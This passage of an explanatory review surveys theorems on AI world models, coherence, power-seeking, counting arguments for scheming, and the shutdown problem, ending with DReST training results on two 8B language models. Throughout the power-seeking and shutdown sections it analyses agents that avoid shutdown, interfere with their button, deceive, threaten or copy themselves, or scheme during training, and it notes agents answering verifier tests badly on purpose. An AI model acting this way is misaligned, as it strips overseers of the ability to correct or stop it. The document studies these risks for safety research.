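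Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound, but the procedure still worked fairly well. For the agents with the most training data, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200. These agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience. The procedure had no access to that model, but the test doesn't show how well it would work on an agent built without one.

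### What this adds to the good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that they summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Richens and colleagues argue that it proves much less: under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model, but by that standard even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count. The newer theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers transition probabilities, which anyone can compare with the environment.

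### How many tasks must the agent master?

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth *n*, but the proof uses only a small selection of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) simplifies the selection further, to goals that ask the agent to choose between making a transition happen *r* times in a row and making it fail to happen *s* times in a row. With these goals the error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than in the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

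The depth limit is essential. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 it breaks the regret bound on some goal. A theorem that required competence at all depths would therefore not apply to any imperfect agent of this type.

Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. Their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so an auditor can use it to check whether an agent has learned a probability the auditor already knows, but not to discover an unknown one. Similarly, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a partial world model from competence at a limited set of tasks.

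### Random choices, hidden states and memory

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes extends it to random policies if δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to press red or blue achieves its goal half the time, which is at least half as often as any policy could. It therefore satisfies the regret bound with δ = 0.5, but we can't infer anything from its choices.

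*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows random policies and requires low regret only on average across the test goals. Real agents are more likely to meet this condition, but it bounds only the average error, so an agent could meet it and still be badly wrong about one dangerous transition.

Cifuentes proves that his result for random policies still holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can achieve them by moving at random until it reaches the right state, perhaps without noticing. It needs the transition probability only to choose its first action. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. The proof also assumes no penalty for taking a long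 time.

Nayebi works with goals of that second type, which are bets on future observations. The correct choice in a yes-or-no bet depends only on whether the event is more likely than not, so two environments with different probabilities can call for the same bets. To recover the probabilities, a tester asks the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. With ten lotteries whose winning chances are evenly spaced, and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

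An agent may also need memory when some information is hidden from it. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a clear advantage. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet badly after at least one of them. Nayebi derives a lower bound on the agent's regret from this.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. The paper tests the result in a corridor that ends in a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls were sometimes swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in 19 per cent of trials, and one that remembered its last few steps in 88 per cent. When the agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not predict from their internal states whether the controls were swapped.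 After an agent with memory had tried one branch and come back, the classifier was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

These results show that memory must contain the information the agent needs to choose its actions, but not that it contains a full model. Yamin and colleagues recover transition probabilities from memory by also assuming that the value of each action can be predicted from it, for a set of goals that test one-step predictions. Their result depends mostly on this assumption, because a memory that is sufficient to predict those values already contains the one-step predictions.

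### What a verifier gains

World-model theorems provide a single method for extracting a world model from any agent in the family. The verifier only has to set goals and observe the agent's choices, without access to weights or activations. Richens and colleagues suggest using the extracted model in safety methods that require one, such as checking an agent's plans before it acts. The model would be more accurate for more capable agents, for which people would need it most.

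The hard part is confirming that an agent belongs to the family. If an agent achieves a goal 95 per cent of the time, its δ for that goal is at most 0.05, because no policy can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. But on the most informative goals, even the best policy succeeds only about half the time. A robot that succeeds half the time on one of these goals might be close to optimal or might be choosing at random, and the verifier can't tell which without knowing the probability it is trying to find. An agent could also recognise the questions and deliberately answer them badly. It would then fall outside the family, even if it were still highly capable at everything else.

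The theorems also do not identify the agent's own goals. The verifier supplies each goal, and the theorems assume that the agent pursues it. A verifier would recover the same model, within the error bound, from a rescue robot and a saboteur that were equally competent at those goals in the same building. The theorems do not show that an agent uses the model to plan, either. To predict what the agent would do with its knowledge, a verifier needs a separate result about what the agent wants. Power-seeking theorems also need assumptions about this.

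### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Coherence arguments try to derive the form of an agent's goals from its competence. They often start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and it assumes four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
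- Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence: adding the same chance of *C* to both *A* and *B* doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

The theorem concludes that there is a function *u*, the agent's utility function, such that the agent considers *A* at least as good as *B* exactly when

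E[*u*(*A*)] ≥ E[*u*(*B*)].

Such a function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not imply that capable agents will meet the four conditions, so a prediction about AI needs a further argument.

That argument usually starts with an agent that violates transitivity. Suppose it prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can lead it round the circle until it holds what it started with and is three pence poorer. This is a dominated choice, because the agent had another option, refusing to trade, that was better by its own lights. The full argument has three steps:

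1. Capable agents avoid dominated choices, because training, competition or their own reflection removes such habits.
2. Agents that avoid dominated choices meet the four conditions, so they maximise expected utility.
3. Agents that maximise expected utility pursue goals in ways that we can predict, for instance by gathering resources.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected the third step in 2018 because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every complete history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that representation theorems may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

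Without limits on the utility function, "every capable agent maximises expected utility" rules out no behaviour. It becomes informative if we assume something about what agents care about. For example, if an agent values money only for what it can buy, paying to go round in a circle is a waste. Defenders of the argument can reply that developers train AI systems to achieve results, so the systems will probably care about results and not about twitching. This is plausible, but it is a claim about training, and the theorem does not support it.

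In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected the second step, because an agent can violate completeness and still avoid dominated choices. For example, a museum robot might have no preference between saving a painting and saving a manuscript. It might prefer the intact painting to the same painting with a scratch, but still have no preference between the scratched painting and the manuscript. The robot is not indifferent between the intact painting and the manuscript, because if it valued them exactly equally, it would prefer the manuscript to the scratched painting. No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would have to assign a single number to each object.

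Such a robot seems easy to exploit. It might swap the intact painting for the manuscript, and then the manuscript for the scratched painting, when it could have kept the intact one. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the intact painting, the robot then refuses the scratched one and keeps the manuscript. It avoids the dominated result without acquiring a preference between the painting and the manuscript.

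The rule requires the robot to remember the options it has turned down, so arguments that assume an agent without internal state don't cover it. The rule also restricts the robot more with each refusal. After a long series of offers, the robot might behave much as if its preferences were complete, depending on what the offers were. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design agents that accept shutdown.

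### AIXI and its universal machine

AIXI maximises expected reward by definition, so the dispute about whether capable agents have utility functions doesn't apply to it. It is still a family of agents, because its prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. Changing it adds at most a constant to the bound on total error, because the predictor keeps receiving data whatever it predicts. AIXI, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior wrongly predicts that departing from some policy will end all reward, AIXI may never depart from that policy and so never correct the error.

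Leike and Hutter used priors of this kind to show how badly AIXI can do. They measured agents by Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is the expected reward across all computable environments, weighted toward those that are simple for a chosen reference machine. Every AIXI is maximally intelligent by this measure when the reference machine is the one it was built on. But for any reference machine, an AIXI built on some other universal machine comes as close as you like to the lowest possible score. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, comes as close as you like to the highest possible score on some reference machine.

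AIXI is Pareto optimal for every choice of universal Turing machine, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this guarantee doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

The proof starts with a policy *B* that does better than policy *A* in some environment. At some point in that environment, the two policies must act differently after the same history. A second environment can behave the same way up to that point, then give full reward forever to an agent that acts as *A* does and nothing to any other. *A* does better than *B* there, so *B* does not dominate *A*. The guarantee holds for every AIXI, but also for an agent that always does nothing.

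The second environment is a trap because one action settles the agent's reward forever. Richens and colleagues exclude permanent traps by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Their theorem covers fewer environments, but an agent must know something about those environments to be competent in them.

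## What follows if most members of a family would be unsafe?

We can't tell what an agent wants just from knowing that it is capable. If it could have any goal, nobody can guarantee that it will accept being shut down, because even one possible goal that gives it a reason to stay on would make the guarantee false. Several researchers have proved the stronger result that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Whether this makes the next agent likely to avoid shutdown depends on what the researchers are counting when they say "most".

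The theorems grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee once someone switches it off.

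### What the theorems count

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes part of this thesis precise for Markov decision processes (MDPs). It fixes the states, actions and transition probabilities, and varies the reward function, which gives each state a number. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

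Shuffling one reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions called an orbit. A comparison such as "going right is better than going left" counts as true for most reward functions if, in every orbit, going right is better under at least as many reward functions as going left is. This definition allows a tie and gives every shuffle in an orbit equal weight.

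One of their two main results concerns power, which they define as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state *s*:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent gets from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay in a state or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the higher of two such numbers. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, with some states relabelled, the first state has at least as much power as the second in most cases.

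The other result compares two actions, *a* and *b*. Suppose the options after *a* include a copy of the options after *b*, and the agent can reach these options only through *a* or *b*. Then *a* is at least as good as *b* for most reward functions. Shutdown in an MDP is usually a state the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues show that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by ending up somewhere else, as long as there are at least two other states where it could stay forever.

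### Three end states

Suppose a robot can end up in the kitchen, in the garage or shut down, and only its final state earns a reward. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three states in six ways.

| Shutdown | Kitchen | Garage | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Garage |
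| 0 | 5 | 10 | Garage |

Shutdown is best in two of the six cases. In either of those, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the kitchen makes the kitchen best, and swapping the rewards for shutdown and the garage makes the garage best. Each case where shutdown is best therefore has two counterparts where it isn't. Any three different rewards would give the same count, and with 100 end states shutdown would be best in only 1 per cent of cases.

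The count is no reason to think the six cases are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Dividing up the harmless states

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses the theorem to predict nearly the opposite behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. In a minimal version, our robot has six end states: the kitchen, the garage and four harmless states that replace shutdown. Each is best in a sixth of the 720 possible shuffles, so a harmless state is best in two thirds of them. With enough harmless states, a harmless state is best in almost every shuffle.

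If the number of states predicts an agent's behaviour, developers can easily solve the problem by building a large Dreamland and letting their agents retire there. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally and treat the whole place much like shutdown. Thorstad has sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the reasoning behind the original prediction, because we could then no longer use the number of states to predict what the agent will do.

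Turner answered a similar objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. A critic could describe one state as a million states that merely look alike, and so reverse the theorem's conclusion. Turner once accepted this objection, but now argues that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the right model. This stops a critic from redrawing the model of a given system at will, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, in which engineers change the environment itself.

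The count also depends on which states the agent's goal can reward differently. If the goal must give all four harmless states the same reward, they count as one, and their share falls from four in six to two in six. If it must also give the kitchen and the garage the same reward, the share rises to one in two. An engineer can look up these distinctions in a small program with an explicit reward function, but nobody knows how to list them for a large neural network.

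### From a count of goals to one agent

Thorstad also objects that an agent is motivated by its actual values, not by shuffles of them. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2 will shut itself down, even though most shuffles of its values would make it do something else. The shuffles matter only if training could easily have given the agent one of them, and Turner and colleagues don't model training.

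Thorstad compares this agent to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the available crimes, many more ways of shuffling the person's values favour crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. This seems right, and it means that we can't use the theorem alone to predict what a particular agent will do. But Thorstad also expects a superintelligent agent to learn reliably that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That is a prediction about training too, and it needs its own evidence, because an agent could understand what people value without wanting the same things.

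Even if an agent avoids shutdown, it may not try to take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it. Power in their sense would be equally useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. As Thorstad notes, money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things.

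Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid counting goals. If an agent needs to keep operating to achieve its goal, any chance that people will override it makes success less likely, so it has some reason to reduce that chance. The argument applies to each such goal separately, so it needs no distribution over goals. It assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. Clark concedes that the result is "an incentive, not a prediction", because the argument doesn't establish how strong the agent's reason is compared with the drawbacks of acting on it.

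### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, which applies to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes *A* to outcomes *B* if shuffling a setting that favours *A* can produce one that favours *B*. If *n* different shuffles do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit (the set of all shuffled versions of a setting), at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*.

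For the robot with three end states, *n* is 2. An agent that always shuts down, whatever its reward function, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the condition with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room under the kind of reward they consider, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave.

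They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that most reward functions will then produce agents that seek power. This is plausible as a claim about what the methods could produce. But developers choose reward functions deliberately, so we can't use the share of possible reward functions that lead to power-seeking to predict how often developers will choose one.

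### Goals that fit the training data

Choosing a reward function doesn't fully determine the goal an agent learns. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers all the goals that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Shuffling the rewards of unseen states doesn't change which behaviour is optimal in training, so every shuffled goal still fits the training data.

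Suppose the agent can reach *n* states that it can visit repeatedly, and that it cares enough about later rewards. Then avoiding shutdown is the best choice under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals, or 90 per cent if *n* is 9. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the *n* states. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but receives the other state's reward on every visit, so if shutdown was the best choice before the swap, it no longer is afterwards. The proof assumes that rewards aren't negative, because otherwise the agent might lose more than it gained by continuing to operate.

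Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. Their own example gives a reason to doubt this. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This was the wrong goal, but the agent was still doing what had worked in training. Most ways of assigning rewards to the unseen states would not have sent it there. Training can therefore favor some unintended goals over others, and a useful forecast depends on knowing which ones it tends to produce.

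### When almost every goal favours power

In some choices, the exact distribution of goals hardly matters. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about. He considers agents whose goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any goal in advance, except that an agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes.

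If an agent can do everything in position *X* that it could do in position *Y*, and more, it is more likely to choose *X*. If *X* widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because every goal that ranks some outcomes above others then favours *X*.

Few real choices are so clear, since most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts the choices of such agents. His example works with three or more outcomes. With four, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of each of the other three. The other position lets it give any one outcome a chance of 1/2 and each of the others a chance of 1/6.

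| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome and dislikes the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants the power to prevent its worst outcome, and the second wants the power to promote its best one. To predict which position a new agent will choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

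Tarsney concludes that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, though an agent may still not seek it if the attempt is too risky or if it already expects to do well without it. In a world where many powerful agents keep each other in check, convergence may predict little. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

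In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts with randomly drawn desires but finds only biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no better than even odds that an agent will promote its own survival, improve its own thinking or acquire resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even the case for preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

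These biases can also conflict. A plan to gain power might give an agent more choices later but leave more to chance, and Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

The disagreement about survival comes partly from different assumptions about what agents can care about. Tarsney suggests, as an idealisation, that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same outcomes as if it had been destroyed, so survival only adds options. In Gallow's model, desires apply to everything about how the world turns out, so an agent could prefer being destroyed to surviving and doing nothing. Tarsney leaves such preferences about an agent's own actions for later work.

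### Counting arguments for scheming

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument for expecting scheming. Very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, but comparatively few goals match what its developers want. If models with any of these goals would behave equally well in training, training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, which treats the number of goals that would lead to scheming as a reason to worry but doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely.

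In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose, for example, that a network must answer yes or no to 20 possible inputs, and the training data give the answers to ten. Of the 1,024 functions that fit the data, only 11 get at least nine of the other ten answers right. Counting functions would therefore give a trained network about a 1 per cent chance of doing this well, but in practice networks often do well on new inputs.

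Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered that the argument should count ways of implementing a function, such as settings of the weights, instead of the functions themselves. Simple functions usually have more implementations, so this count can explain why networks generalise. But it doesn't settle whether schemers are common, because nobody knows how many settings produce a schemer and how many produce a sincerely helpful model.

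Member 4's share of the four-member robot family depends on whether we count policies or the settings that produce them. Member 4, which goes in both C and D, is one of four policies. Now suppose three switches control the robot in C and D. If the first switch is on, the second controls both C and D, and the third does nothing. If the first is off, the second controls C and the third controls D. Three of the eight settings make the robot go in both.

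| What is counted | Share that goes in both C and D |
|---|---|
| Policies | 25% |
| Switch settings | 37.5% |
| Training runs, if the second and third switches start at "go" | 100% |
| Training runs, if they start at "stop" | 0% |

The last two rows assume that training changes a switch only when the data require it. Since the data contain no examples of C or D, training leaves the second and third switches unchanged. Counting switch settings reflects how the robot is built, but only the last two rows reflect how it is trained.

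Some arguments that a model would have dangerous goals rely on how training works rather than on how many such goals exist. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a model with misaligned goals would behave as its supervisors want while it expects them to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goals behind it. But a sincerely helpful model would also earn high reward, so the argument still needs a reason why training would produce the misaligned model more often.

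### From a count to a forecast

Limited knowledge about training can sometimes be enough to turn a count into a forecast. Let *s* be the share of goals that are safe when all goals count equally. Suppose training makes no goal more than *c* times as likely as it would be under equal weighting. Then

P(training produces a safe goal) ≤ *cs*.

If one goal in 100 is safe and *c* is 10, training produces an unsafe goal at least 90 per cent of the time. If *c* is 100, that lower bound falls to zero, because training might produce a safe goal every time. Developers are trying to make a few goals far more likely than the rest, so anyone who uses the proportion of unsafe goals to predict the result of training needs evidence that developers will largely fail.

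Repeated training runs can provide more direct evidence. In CoinRun, researchers could train agents with different seeds, move the coin to several new places and record where each agent goes. If every agent ran to the end of the level, the sampling bound described earlier would give an upper limit on the share of future agents that don't, without anyone having to count the possible goals. A test of whether agents avoid shutdown would need to give trained agents a realistic opportunity to do so, and would be informative only if they didn't recognise it as a test.

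## Can acceptance of shutdown be guaranteed for a whole class of agents?

A proof that covers every agent whose preferences meet stated conditions might show whether the next agent will accept shutdown, which counting possible goals can't do. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes a 2015 definition of a "corrigible" agent by Nate Soares and colleagues. Such an agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

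In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) works with three narrower demands: an agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The problem concerns agents that know about the button and can interfere with it. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero doesn't pose this problem, because it doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't stop them if it did.

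### Why an agent would interfere with its button

Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. By its own estimate, the chance of a press is *f* if it tries to prevent one, *g* if it leaves the button alone and *h* if it tries to cause one, with *f* < *g* < *h*. Its choice affects nothing else. Let *P* be what the agent expects after a press, and *U* what it expects if nobody presses the button. Thornley considers all agents that meet six conditions:

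- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to judge its present actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it finds them equally good.
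- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent.
- Transitivity, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers *U* to *P* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *U* and a correspondingly lower chance of *P*.

Thornley proves that every such agent tries to prevent the press if it prefers *U* to *P*, and tries to cause the press if it prefers *P* to *U*.

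In the proof, an agent that leaves the button alone gets *P* with probability *g* and *U* with probability 1 − *g*. If it tries to prevent a press, it gets *P* with probability *f* and *U* with probability 1 − *f*. The agent doesn't mind having interfered, so *P* and *U* are each as good after interference as after restraint. The only remaining difference is that interference makes *U* more likely, so by Better Chances an agent that prefers *U* must prefer to interfere. In this setting, it will interfere even if doing so lowers the chance of a press only from 50 to 49 per cent.

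The theorem holds for agents of any design and with any goal, and it doesn't assume that they have a utility function. It doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between *U* and *P*, but Thornley argues that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Pairing each of the six short outcomes with each of the six long ones gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are complete, it lacks a preference between two outcomes only when it values them equally. If it values three facts in a short run and two in a long run equally, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long run. Each short outcome can therefore equal at most one long outcome in value, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

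In practice, interfering with a button takes time and energy, but a patient agent may be willing to spend them. Suppose the same agent would rather discover 101 facts at its second step than 50 at its first, and gains nothing from a step without discoveries. It then prefers finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first and then shutting down, so it would give up all 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. Thornley proves that more patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, but impatient agents are of little use.

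### Which condition to give up

To be sure that an agent will not interfere with its shutdown button, a designer must be sure that it violates at least one condition of these theorems. The proposals can be grouped by the condition they drop.

| Condition dropped | Proposal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Train an aversion to interfering with the button | The aversion may be too narrow or too weak |
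| Option Set Independence | Add a correcting term to the utility function, so that the agent is always indifferent to a press | The agent has no reason to look after the button or to build successors that respect it |
| Completeness | Train the agent to have no preference about when it shuts down | The agent may give up useful work |
| Patience | Reward early results much more than later ones | Less patience makes the agent less useful |
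| Backward Induction | None that looks practical | An agent that can't think one step ahead is hardly useful |

The most obvious approach is to train an agent to be averse to resisting shutdown. A trainer can penalise the agent for blocking access to the shutdown button, but the agent could also mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. Training against each method might teach the agent to avoid only those methods. Even an agent with a general aversion might resist shutdown when it finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either problem.

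*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals that instead change the agent's beliefs or goals. An agent that thought shutdown was impossible would see no difference between *f*, *g* and *h*. An agent whose final goal was to shut down, and which worked only to achieve that, would want the shutdown button pressed, so this proposal accepts the theorem's conclusion. Another proposal has the agent treat a request to shut down as evidence that shutting down serves its goal. Carey and Everitt warn that such an agent may ignore instructions if it starts with inaccurate beliefs or deals with a person who isn't very rational.

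### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, which an agent can lack without making dominated choices. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls this pattern of preferences Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers five facts to four when both trajectories have the same length, but has no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches incomplete preferences by starting from the behaviour people want. The agent should refuse to spend resources on causing or preventing a press of the shutdown button, but should spend them on getting better results both if the button is pressed and if it isn't.

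Outside simple games, an agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule for uncertain choices called Neutrality+. Let *u*(*X* | *l*) be the value of option *X* if shutdown comes after *l* steps. If *X* and *Y* both give a positive chance to the same finite set *L* of lengths, the agent chooses *X* over *Y* whenever

∑ *u*(*X* | *l*) > ∑ *u*(*Y* | *l*), with both sums over all *l* in *L*.

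The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. One test question for this proposal asks a model to draft a mayor's speech and lets it spend some of its time making an early shutdown less likely.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 13 |
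| Pay to stay on longer | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 11 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will give up some score to interfere with its shutdown, but one that follows Neutrality+ won't. The loss only weakly deterred the patient fact-finder, whereas any loss is enough to deter a neutral agent if it lowers the score at every trajectory length.

The same formula shows the limits of this protection. If seizing extra computers would both delay shutdown and improve the speech at every length, an agent that follows Neutrality+ would prefer to seize them. The rule also doesn't apply when one option makes some length impossible, as a guaranteed way to avoid early shutdown would. POST then requires only that the agent choose between the lengths at random, which doesn't ensure that it leaves the button alone.

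### Training agents to be neutral

The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), puts an agent through the same environment many times without letting it remember earlier rounds. In round *i*, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most coins the agent could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* cancels the advantage a long trajectory would get from having more coins. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the factor in front of *c*/*m* is 0.9 for the long trajectory and about 1.11 for the short one. An agent that remembered its earlier choices would alternate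 between the lengths, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length with equal probability.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced this reward and proved that every optimal policy for it chooses evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible at each. The proof doesn't cover policies that are less than optimal, and the experiments used simple agents in a single grid of squares.

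Cullen and colleagues trained neural network agents on 976 grids, some with DReST and others with an ordinary reward, and tested them on 200 new grids. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. When trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, the DReST agents collected 74 per cent of what was available at the episode length they chose, compared with 67 per cent for the ordinary agents. On a scale where 1 means choosing between two lengths with even odds, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and the ordinary agents 0. The researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids.

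A June 2026 post about the same project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results for two language models with eight billion parameters. Training used tasks in which the model chose a definite length. The main test used uncertain tasks, like the speech example, in which acting to stay on always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length.

| Model | Chance of choosing the longer run | Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer |
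|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 99.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 48.7% | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 78.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 50.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% |

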